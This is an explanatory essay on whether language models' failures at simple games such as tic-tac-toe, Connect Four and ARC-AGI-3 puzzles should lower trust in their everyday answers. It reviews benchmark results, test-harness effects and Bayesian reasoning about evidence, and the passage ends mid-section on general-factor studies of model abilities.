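# Whether to trust language-model answers when models fail simple games

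## The claim that failing simple games should lower trust

Large language models are programs that write text in reply to text. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, draft letters, write code and get advice. Researchers have tested them on simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with the rules and the whole board in the prompt, and many models have played badly. Some of those researchers conclude that people should trust these models less in ordinary work.

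One of the plainest arguments that failing simple games should lower trust comes from a chemistry institute at the University of Groningen. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay*, Carvalho, Knap and Pollice (2024) tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) on small games and puzzles. They wanted to know whether the models could handle the strategic and spatial reasoning that chemistry demands, so alongside the board games they set tasks with Lego bricks and with molecules drawn in typed characters. The paper, revised in 2025, concludes that if models cannot reason accurately on novel data, they "should not be trusted to do so in ...", and that if models already struggle with simple games, "users should be more critical of their outputs".

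These sentences make claims of different strength, although Carvalho and colleagues join them with "That is", as though they meant the same thing. The sentence about standard applications is the stronger claim, since it implies that people should stop giving a model any everyday work that needs fresh reasoning. To follow the sentence about being more critical, a user only has to read the model's answers more carefully and can otherwise carry on as before.

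The strong claim is also ambiguous. Read literally, "to do so" refers to reasoning on novel data, which makes the claim trivial, since nobody should trust a system to do what it cannot do. The claim matters only if much everyday work requires such reasoning. Carvalho and colleagues do not define "standard applications", and they call the one use they name nearby, scientific research, "advanced". The phrase most naturally refers to the work most people bring to a chatbot: question answering, summarising, drafting, coding and advice.

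### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Models fail at games even when the prompt gives them the rules and the current position.
2. So they do not reason reliably on problems that are new to them.
3. Everyday uses need that kind of reasoning.
4. So users should trust the models less in everyday use.

The only measured part of this claim is that models fail at games. In the ChildPlay board games, the model always moved first against an opponent that picked its moves at random, and it lost if it made an illegal move. Carvalho and colleagues counted wins, losses, missed wins and missed blocks. Even GPT-4o, the best of the four models at tic-tac-toe, did worse than an exhaustive search does against the same opponent. A critic can dispute the harness (the software around a model in a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains, and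 what it may use), but the code for the board games is public and anyone can run them again.

Extending results from games to new problems in general requires an inference. Carvalho and colleagues support it by arguing that drawing boards in typed characters keeps contamination low, meaning that the models are less likely to have seen the test material in training and so cannot simply recite it. This argument relies heavily on how the boards are drawn. Rada and Lisý (2026), who also test models on small games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, expect tic-tac-toe to appear often in training text, with examples of both good and bad play. The main dispute is whether losing at such a familiar game reveals anything about unfamiliar problems.

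The claim that everyday uses need such reasoning is an assumption, and Carvalho and colleagues collected no data on it. It is surely true of some tasks. Finding the bug in a program that nobody has seen before is clearly a new problem, while making a stiff email friendlier is much less of one.

The paper's conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that users now trust models too much. Users who become "more critical" trust models less than they do now, but someone who already checks every figure a model produces has little trust to lose.

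Other writers have reached similar conclusions from thinner evidence. In Mind Matters' *ChatGPT-5 Tries Out “Rotated” Tic-Tac-Toe. You Be the Judge…* (2025), the economist Gary Smith told GPT-5 that he had invented a version of tic-tac-toe in which the board turns 90 degrees before play begins. The model correctly replied that the turn doesn't change the game, but then explained at length why it would make the game harder for people. It also ranked three rotations from most to least confusing, although an empty grid looks the same after all of them. Smith asked how anyone could trust such a system for expert advice. In Mind Matters (2025) a month later, he applied the warning to advice and decisions with potentially serious consequences, which is narrower than "standard applications" and easier to defend. His evidence differs in kind from the ChildPlay results, though, because GPT-5 played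 no game in the tic-tac-toe exchange and instead failed to notice that a question had no substance.

The 2025 post *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe*, on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, draws a milder lesson from Smith's test. It presents such examples as a useful reminder that a model gives plausible responses, much as a student drilled on generic essay questions might without attending to the actual question. A commenter partly disagreed and blamed poor spatial reasoning. This matters because a purely spatial weakness would affect answers about floor plans and molecules but have little to do with the minutes of a meeting.

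### Why a simple game persuades

Most of the tasks people give language models are hard to grade. A summary of a contract can be wrong in ways that only a lawyer would catch, and when researchers want to score thousands of such answers, they often use another language model to do it. Rada and Lisý complain that this kind of scoring can fail to distinguish sound reasoning from text that merely looks plausible. Small games avoid this problem because their rules determine who won, and a computer can find the best move by trying every continuation.

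Two terms make this exact. In a fully observable game the player sees everything needed to choose the best move, with no hidden cards or pieces. An optimal move is one that an exhaustive search of the game could have chosen. (Carvalho and colleagues describe all their board games as fully observable, which is a slip in the case of Battleship, where the opponent's ships are hidden. Tic-tac-toe and Connect Four do qualify.)

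In this position, the rows and columns are numbered from 0 to 2, as in the ChildPlay prompt. The model plays X and moves next.

```
      0   1   2
  0   O |   |
     ---+---+---
  1   O | X | X
     ---+---+---
  2     |   |
```

O has two marks in the left column and will complete it next turn unless X blocks. X has no winning move, so its only optimal move is the bottom-left square (row 2, column 0), and correct play from there ends in a draw. Any of the other four squares lets O win next turn. The most tempting of them is the top right, which would give X two separate lines that each need one more mark. Players call this a fork, and it normally wins, but here O would complete the left column before X could finish either line.

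The claim appeals largely because a reader needs no training to see the mistake. Models make similar mistakes in real games against each other. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) reproduces a game in which Gemini 2.0 Flash missed a winning move in the sixth round and lost in the seventh to GPT-4o, which had also played imprecisely. Models have improved since. The strongest that Rada and Lisý tested in 2026 play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, though smaller ones still make mistakes, and even the strongest lose to a search program at Connect Four.

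### Good advice, bad moves

The ChildPlay models gave sound advice on how to play. When Carvalho and colleagues asked for optimal strategy, GPT-3.5 recommended taking the centre and blocking the opponent's winning moves. GPT-4o added that a player should build forks, and that "when a two-in-a-row pattern appears, immediately block your opponent". In the position above, the two halves of this advice call for different moves, and a player has to look at the board to see which comes first. When they played, the same models missed blocks and wins, and GPT-3.5 also lost games by choosing squares in the middle row that were already taken.

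Language models may fail simple games partly because of how they produce answers. A model splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Layers of computation then mix information between the tokens, giving more weight to those that matter most to each other, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process does not require the model to consider the opponent's replies. The model has to do that within the layers or write out the analysis as text before choosing a move.

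The ChildPlay prompt told the model to give only a row and a column, "else you lose", so the model could not write anything before its move. Newer systems often write intermediate steps before a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that use extra computing power to do this, with especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. So asking for strategy and asking for only a move are rather different tests. A model can give general advice about tic-tac-toe by writing a familiar kind of passage, but the right move depends on the current board.

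Researchers call the mismatch the knowing-doing gap, and they have found it well beyond tic-tac-toe. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested whether Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, could write out a standard rule for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, compute the numbers the rule calls for, and act on them. The experimenters marked the computation and the choice separately, so a model could pass one and fail the other. Agents that keep notes from game to game show something similar. In one case from *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, a 2026 study of people and language agents, an agent had already written itself rules about holding corners and preserving mobility (the number of legal moves open to it) but lost 11 to 25.

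The cause of the gap is unsettled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), discussing how models reason about other people's beliefs, lists three candidate explanations. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when something in the prompt calls for it, or it may have the knowledge without any connection to the process that selects an action. The difference matters to users because a better prompt might help if the ability is unused, but not if it is missing. People have the gap too. Many know the rules of chess, but few can play several moves ahead in their heads. Still, the ChildPlay result shows that a model's good explanation of how to do a task is weak evidence that it will do the task well.

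### What "trust" means here

Engineers and psychologists debated trust in machines long before chatbots existed. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review that covers autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be worse off as a result. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour.

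For language models, it is easier to work with a narrower definition of trust as a user's belief about how likely a model's answer is to be right. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the answer. Reliance often doesn't match trust. A nurse may think a model is almost certainly right about a dose and look it up anyway, and a student with ten minutes to a deadline may paste in a paragraph she only half believes. Lee and See name workload and self-confidence among the other factors that affect reliance.

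Trust is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right on the task at hand. If a model answers 90 in 100 questions correctly, a user who expects about 90 is calibrated. One who expects 99 shows what Lee and See call overtrust, and one who expects 60 shows distrust. Both can cause harm. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

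With language models, the corresponding failures are overreliance and underreliance. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers or delegating work that the model cannot do reliably. Underreliance means rejecting correct answers or not asking questions that the model would have answered correctly.

In these terms, Carvalho and colleagues claim that users trust the models more than their accuracy warrants, and they offer the games as evidence about accuracy. They measured neither how much users trust the models nor how often the models are right on everyday tasks. Their advice also treats all of a model's outputs alike. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust tracks the separate functions of a machine. A pilot with high functional specificity may trust an autopilot to hold altitude but watch it closely on the approach. A user who reads about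 a lost game of tic-tac-toe and then trusts everything the model writes less shows very little functional specificity.

Drawing this kind of distinction is unusually important with language models because their capabilities are jagged, meaning that they fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. Another post on Gelman's blog describes a similar contrast in its title, *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025). An even closer contrast appears in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, where Julian Togelius, a professor at the university, explains that a model can write a playable game from one prompt but cannot play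 one. A programmer who judged the model's code by how well it plays would therefore throw away working programs.

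## What the game tests found and how the test setup changes the score

Carvalho and colleagues tested four models, two that OpenAI released in November 2023 and two that it released in the summer of 2024. The leading models at the end of 2026 are several generations newer, so the published scores are out of date. They are still worth studying because they show how much a single setting can change a score.

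### Four models from 2023 and 2024

The ChildPlay prompts gave no examples of play. Carvalho and colleagues ran every model at four values of temperature, a setting that most chatbot users never see. It controls how random the choice of each token is. The software raises the model's probability for each possible token to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws a token at random using those new probabilities. Suppose a model gives the centre square 80% and a corner 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the centre 80% of the time, at 0.5 about 94% and at 1.5 about 72%. At zero, it always picks the most probable option.

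These are the percentages of tic-tac-toe games that each model won:

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 77 | 69 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 92 | 85 | 88 |

An exhaustive search, which plays perfectly, won 996 of 1,000 games (99.6%) against the same random opponent and drew the other four. A player with no skill, who moves first and picks empty squares at random, beats another random player in about 58% of games. GPT-3.5 never reached 58%, GPT-4o-mini barely passed it, and GPT-4o fell short of it at temperature zero. GPT-3.5 did so badly partly because it chose occupied squares, which the random player never does.

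GPT-4o scored 50% at temperature zero and 92% with a little randomness, which is odd because randomness shouldn't make a player better. GPT-4o-mini rose from 10% to 59% with the same change. The likely reason is repetition. At temperature zero a model gives the same reply whenever it sees the same board, and in ChildPlay it always moved first. If it plays badly in a position that comes up early, it repeats the mistake and loses game after game. A score at temperature zero may therefore reflect a handful of positions more than tic-tac-toe as a whole, and someone could truthfully quote either GPT-4o score to make the model look good or bad.

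The Connect Four scores look better, with best results between 76% and 80%, but a player could do equally well by dropping every piece into the middle column. On ChildPlay's default board of seven rows and seven columns, the random opponent has a one-in-seven chance of landing there on each turn, so the stack reaches four without interruption with probability (6/7)³, or 63%. If the opponent lands there after the player's first or second piece, the column still has room for another four, which raises the total to about 80%, even if the player forfeits once the column is full. Carvalho and colleagues noticed that the models favoured the middle column and kept choosing it after it had filled up, and a test against a random opponent can't distinguish that habit from strategy.

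GPT-4o won no game of Battleship at any temperature, because it made illegal moves. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, did best, winning 10% of its games. GPT-4o's zero is one of the least informative results in the study, since a model that forfeits early has hardly begun to search for ships. Even a perfect player also has to guess, because the ships are hidden.

The other tasks gave equally uneven results. At its best setting, GPT-4o correctly named a simple shape, drawn in ones on a field of zeros, 97% of the time. It produced a valid Lego structure in 36% of attempts. On the task closest to a chemist's work, transcribing molecules, no model got more than about 6% right.

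Carvalho and colleagues didn't test step-by-step prompting, which they suggest for future work, and they accept that typed characters may be a poor way to represent a board. Their scores show how the four models played without being prompted to reason first. That was a fair thing to measure in 2024, but the scores are a poor guide to models that reason before they answer.

Gary Smith's August 2025 exchange with GPT-5 about a rotated tic-tac-toe board is even harder to interpret, partly because it was a single conversation. At the time, ChatGPT offered several models under the GPT-5 name, some quick and some that reasoned at length, so the name doesn't identify which one Smith used. Other people who tried the same joke on a reasoning version got the answer that an empty board looks the same after the turn, sometimes along with new confusions. The exchange shows that a model sold in 2025 could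 produce this kind of nonsense, but not how often.

### Newer models against a perfect opponent

Rada and Lisý ran a much more careful test in August 2026. Their software, PlyBench, describes the position and the legal moves in ordinary language. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and the makers of open models, and set reasoning effort to high where the provider allowed it. Each model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe against each of three opponents, moving first in half of them. One opponent moved at random, one was a program with a limited search budget, and one played perfectly.

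They also graded single moves as optimal or poor, leaving out positions in which every legal move was equally good, since nobody can go wrong there. The results against the perfect opponent look like this, where a forfeit means an illegal or unreadable move:

| Model | Poor moves per 100 | Games lost | Games forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 12.0 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.9 | 12 | 8 |
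| GPT-5 mini | 7.8 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4.4 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.3 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.9 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can beat a perfect tic-tac-toe player, so every game a model neither lost nor forfeited was a draw. Most of the smaller models made between 4 and 12 poor moves per 100, but they lost a larger share of their games than that rate might suggest, because a perfect opponent can win after a single poor move.

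Rada and Lisý describe their three strongest models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, as near-optimal at tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than that description suggests, drawing all 100 games. The description is generous to GLM-5.2, which lost as many games as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a model from the cheapest group.

The win rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o won 92% of its ChildPlay games against a random opponent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 93% of its PlyBench games against one, but the one-point difference is not a fair measure of two years of progress. The ChildPlay models always moved first, which is an advantage. The PlyBench models moved second in half their games, and even a perfect player draws more often when moving second. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew the seven games it didn't win, whereas GPT-4o lost six.

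Models make far fewer poor moves when they reason longer before moving. Rada and Lisý reran two of the smaller models at lower effort. GPT-5 mini made about 24 poor moves per 100 at low effort, 11 at medium and 8 at high, while GPT-5 nano made 27, 16 and 12. From low to high effort, the text generated per move grew fivefold for GPT-5 mini and sevenfold for GPT-5 nano. A user who leaves a chatbot on its fastest setting may be getting performance closer to the low-effort results than to the high-effort ones.

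The software around the model can matter more than the effort setting. Rada and Lisý also built agents that store notes on past games and retrieve them before moving, all running on GPT-5 nano at medium effort. Their first version, adapted from a system for answering questions, didn't draw a single game of tic-tac-toe against the perfect opponent. Most of its games failed because parts of the software misread one another's output or passed on an invalid move. A version with a strict message format and a tidier memory drew 82% of games, and adding written reflections and rules raised that to 87%. The first version's score alone would have suggested that the model couldn't play the game.

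The models handled Nim better than tic-tac-toe. Players take turns removing stones from one of several piles. In the version Rada and Lisý used, the piles start at 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever takes the last stone loses. A player can find the best move by arithmetic. In binary the piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111, which puts four ones in the units column and two in each of the other columns. Except when only single stones remain, the player about to move loses against perfect play if every column holds an even number of ones. The second player can therefore always win from this start, and the three strongest models each won all 50 of their games moving second against the perfect opponent. Rada and Lisý suggest that a model finds it easier to apply a known formula than to watch for threats and blocks on a grid.

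### The same game in disguise

Tic-tac-toe is so familiar that a model's mistakes could come from faulty recall rather than weak reasoning. Rada and Lisý tested this by rewriting the rules so that the game looks different but every position has an exact counterpart in the original.

The mildest disguise replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name. A stronger one turns the board into numbers. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe, because the nine numbers fit in a grid where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

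```
  2   7   6
  9   5   1
  4   3   8
```

In the position from the previous section, O threatens to complete the left column. In the number game, this means O holds 2 and 9, and X holds 5 and 1. X must claim 4 before O does, because 2 + 9 + 4 = 15. A person who can play tic-tac-toe without thinking would have to stop and work this out.

Rada and Lisý also tested a version with 5 added to every number, which raised the winning total to 30 and removed the familiar square. The last version was a story about two players who try to cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps, choosing lengths that neither has used yet.

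The changes between versions barely affected the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in every version, and GPT-5.4 made no more than 3 poor moves per 100 in any of them. The weaker models had trouble with different versions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made about 1 poor move per 100 with the shifted numbers, fewer than on the ordinary board, but about 30 in the river story. Qwen 3.5 made none in the plain number game and 28 in the story. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS did worst with the shifted numbers, each making more than 20.

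The results show that no single disguise hurt every model. Rada and Lisý go further and conclude that performance is largely independent of how the game is presented. That holds for the best models and for the mild disguises, but with the river story, two of the six weaker models went from 4 or 5 poor moves per 100 to nearly 30.

To learn whether the models recognised the disguised game, Rada and Lisý also read summaries of their written reasoning and counted how often a model named tic-tac-toe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in only about a quarter of the summaries for the shifted numbers, where it played almost perfectly. So good play doesn't seem to depend on recognising the game, though a model may recognise it without writing the name down. Models also wrote far more text per move when the disguise was harder. GPT-5 nano wrote about twice as much for the river story as for the ordinary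 board. These results count against the simplest dismissal of the failures, that the models were misremembering a familiar game, and against the simplest version of the complaint that models can only recite.

### Losing to a search program at Connect Four

The three strongest models did much worse at Connect Four. Each won all ten of its games against a random opponent but none of its ten games against a search program.

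The program uses Monte Carlo tree search. To choose a move, it plays out many imaginary games from the current position, finishing each with random moves, and records which first moves led to the most wins. As the results come in, it plays more games with the moves that have done well and builds a tree of likely continuations. Rada and Lisý limited it to 5,000 imaginary games, which makes it strong but still able to make mistakes.

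Whether losing to the search program counts as failing a simple game depends on whether "simple" means easy to learn or easy to play well. A child can learn the rules of Connect Four in a minute, but the game has more than four trillion possible positions, compared with 5,478 for tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý argue that a casual player can master all of their games, but they didn't test any people against the search program, and plenty of casual players would probably lose to it too. The models also had to choose each move in a single reply and couldn't write and run a search program of their own.

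The small number of games is another weakness. Ten games without a win are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true winning rate as high as 28%, which would still be poor.

The length of the games is stronger evidence of weak play than the score. Under perfect play, a Connect Four game lasts 41 moves, about 20 for each player. GLM-5.2 made only 6.2 moves on average before it lost, GPT-5.4 made 10.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.9. The opponent needs at least four pieces to win, so GLM-5.2 typically lost soon after a loss first became possible. It may have overlooked three in a row with an open end, the same kind of blunder as a missed block in tic-tac-toe, or walked into two threats at once, which takes more foresight to avoid. Rada and Lisý didn't grade single moves in Connect Four, so their results don't show which happened. The results suggest that strong models of mid-2026 played this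 game weakly, which is a real limitation, but they don't show that the models were unable to see a row of three.

### One model, two scores

The clearest example of a test setup changing a score is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. A tic-tac-toe prompt explains how to win, but an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to work out both the rules and the goal by pressing buttons and watching what changes. ARC Prize keeps some of the games secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

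The score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a player who solves every game but takes far more actions than the baseline still scores low. This makes headlines easy to misread, because the score isn't the share of games won. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average human tester would score about 48%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 both scored under 1% in the first tests. The foundation studied 160 runs by the two models and traced the failures to three recurring reasoning errors. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. This puzzled OpenAI's staff, because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics, so they reviewed its attempts.

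OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each action, and that the official harness discarded this reasoning after the action. On the next turn the model could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its early experiments in a game that a player can learn only by experimenting.

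OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and used compaction, which summarises the record when it grows too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With these two settings, the model's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% under the official harness to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

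There was reason for some suspicion of OpenAI's explanation for its own model's poor result, but ARC Prize then ran both kinds of harness itself on OpenAI's next model. It published the results in September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its reasoning and uses compaction, and that run cost $19,000 rather than $26,000. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

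Those two headline numbers come from different effort settings. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6% with the standard harness and 98.4% with the one that kept its reasoning. Raising the effort to maximum added 24 points to the standard score and didn't change the other. When the model kept its reasoning, it didn't need to think hard on every turn, presumably because it had already done the thinking.

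OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says that the model "saturates" the test. Within days, Constantin (2026) argued the opposite in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, comparing the two scores and noting that ARC Prize had revised five of its metrics after the launch. The title goes too far, because the 99.9% score required both a good model and a good harness. With the same two settings, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, and with the standard harness, the official score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between one model and the next.

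The gap between the two test setups persisted after GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% with the standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, at 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Argon shrinks from 20.5 points with the standard harness to 2.5 points with reasoning preserved.

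Which score to believe depends on what the reader wants to know. ARC Prize uses one plain harness for every company so that it can compare models on equal terms. The higher score is a better guide for someone who uses ChatGPT, because OpenAI keeps reasoning and compaction switched on there. But many people use these models through other software, such as an assistant their employer built. If its developers used an older interface or the wrong settings, the model may lose its reasoning between turns, and the lower score is the better guide. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that the model had scored 100% but users still complained about its failures.

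The harness does not explain every lost game of tic-tac-toe. Forgetting is disastrous in ARC-AGI-3 because the player has to discover the rules and then remember them. Tic-tac-toe is fully observable, so a player can find the best move from the current board without knowing the earlier moves. GPT-5 mini had the rules and the board in its prompt when it missed a block, so lost memory does not explain that mistake.

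### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A similar dispute had begun in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models four puzzles and steadily increased the difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Another was a river crossing with a small boat. The models did well on small versions and failed completely beyond a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Rada and Lisý cite the study as the most visible evidence that skill at mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to simple puzzles with many steps.

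Alex Lawsen published a reply the same month, with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as an author. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a model that has to list them all reaches its output limit before it finishes. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The models got no credit on those puzzles. When Lawsen asked the models to write a short program that would solve the large tower, instead of listing the moves, they did.

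The point about the river crossings is correct, and those results should be thrown out. The point about output limits explains less, because ten disks take 1,023 moves, which should fit within the limits of the time, and several models were already failing at around that size. Writing a program is also a different task from carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake. Writing the program is the more useful skill for most purposes, but the mistakes matter to someone who wants a model to follow a long procedure step by step.

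### Reading a reported failure

By asking eight questions, a reader can judge fairly well how much a model's reported loss at a simple game matters. Many reports, especially on social media, leave several of these questions unanswered, in which case the failure deserves little weight until somebody repeats it.

- Which model was it, and when? The full version name matters, since one product name can cover a fast model and a much stronger one. A result more than a year old probably describes a model that most people have stopped using.
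- How much reasoning could the model do before it moved? Look for an effort setting, and for any instruction to reply with the move and nothing else.
- Could it use tools? A model that can run code can write a short program that searches every line of tic-tac-toe, and then its own foresight hardly matters. The winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award, as Faisal reports, gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.
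- What did it remember from one turn to the next? This is crucial when the player has to discover the rules, and much less so when the prompt repeats the whole position each time.
- How did it see the board? A grid of typed characters, a sentence listing the occupied squares and a screenshot are three different tests. A failure that appears in only one of them may be a reading problem.
- Who was the opponent? A random one lets bad habits win, and a perfect one turns every slip into a loss. Stronger isn't always harder, either. In the tests by Rada and Lisý, GPT-OSS drew 80 games against the perfect player but only 68 against the weaker search program, perhaps because the program's odd moves led to positions that the model had rarely seen.
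- Were the bad moves illegal or merely poor? Of the 32 games that GPT-OSS failed to draw against the search program, it forfeited 23 with moves that were illegal or that the software couldn't read, and lost only 9 on the board. A forfeit can come from a misplaced bracket. A legal move that ignores an open threat is better evidence of weak play.
- How many games were there? If a model wins none of n games, its true winning rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by n. That allows about 3% after 100 games and around 30% after ten. After a single game, such as one in a screenshot, it rules out almost nothing.

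## What a failure in a game says about a different task

Suppose a reported failure holds up under all eight questions, so that a current model plays tic-tac-toe badly on ordinary settings and over many games. Someone who uses that model to draft letters or plan deliveries still has to decide how much, if at all, the failure should change their trust in it for those tasks. They can work this out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

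### How far one failure should move the odds

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If one possibility is three times as likely as another, the odds are 3 to 1. For a failed game, the rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance that an unreliable model fails the game ÷ chance that a reliable model fails it)

"Reliable" and "unreliable" here describe how the model performs on the user's task, not in the game. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, the only part of the calculation that depends on the game. However silly the mistake looks, a failure counts against the model only to the extent that a model unreliable at the user's task is more likely to make it than a reliable one.

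In an invented example, a model is either reliable, making mistakes on 2% of a user's tasks, or unreliable, making mistakes on 15%. The user thinks the two equally likely. The model then fails a game that reliable models fail 50% of the time and unreliable ones 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the odds that the model is unreliable rise from even to 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%. The expected error rate on the user's tasks rises from 8.5% to about 10%.

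The user would have learned more if the model had passed the game. Reliable models pass half the time and unreliable ones 20% of the time, so a pass favours the reliable model by 2.5 to 1 and lowers the expected error rate to 5.7%. A failure is weaker evidence in this example because reliable models also fail half the time.

Suppose the user now gives the model fifty of their own tasks, and it gets all of them right. A reliable model does this with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, and an unreliable one with probability 0.85⁵⁰, or about 0.03%. The result shifts the odds towards the model being reliable by a factor of about 1,200, and the lost game barely changes that. Four correct answers would have been enough to outweigh the game. A single mistake on the user's tasks would shift the odds the other way by a factor of 7.5 (0.15 ÷ 0.02), far more than the game did. The calculation assumes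 that the tasks are of the same kind and that the user notices every mistake, which is often difficult.

### When the result carries no information

If reliable and unreliable models fail a game equally often, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a model is reliable. This happens whenever a test is too hard for every model. None of the three strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested won a game of Connect Four against their search program, so that failure to win doesn't help anyone choose between the three.

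A loss is also weak evidence when people report only the losses. Suppose an otherwise reliable model loses half its games, and someone plays up to ten and posts the first loss. They will have a loss to post 99.9% of the time. With an unreliable model the chance is even closer to 100%, so the post barely helps readers tell the two apart. Repeated reports of the same mistake add little, because if a model always errs in one position, a hundred screenshots of that error count as one piece of evidence.

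A user may also have enough evidence about a model's performance on a task that its failure in a game doesn't matter. A bookkeeper who has checked a model's work on thousands of similar invoices knows roughly how often it makes mistakes on them, and a lost game is no reason to change that estimate.

At the other extreme, a failure is strong evidence when reliable models almost never fail. If 2% of reliable models and 40% of unreliable ones lost a certain game, a loss would multiply the odds that a model is unreliable by 20. Tic-tac-toe is closer to this case than it was in 2024, because the best models now play it almost perfectly. But a model that still loses is probably a small, cheap one or one running at low effort, and a user can often learn that from the product's name and settings.

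### Whether abilities move together

The 50% and 80% in the example were made up, and nobody has published such figures for tic-tac-toe and letter writing. But researchers have measured how closely models' scores on different benchmarks (standard tests with known answers) rise and fall together.

The usual method is factor analysis, which starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, one number per model, a sort of weighted average of its scores, can reproduce most of the table. That number is the model's score on a general factor. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the average of the squared loadings is the share of the differences between models that the factor explains. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the idea to Charles Spearman, who noticed in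 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people, the general factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the differences.

A single general factor often explains more of the differences in test scores among language models than among people. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one that explained 65.6% of the differences across 12 tests. The tests' average loading on that factor was 0.81, which implies that two typical tests correlate at about 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a general factor explained 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

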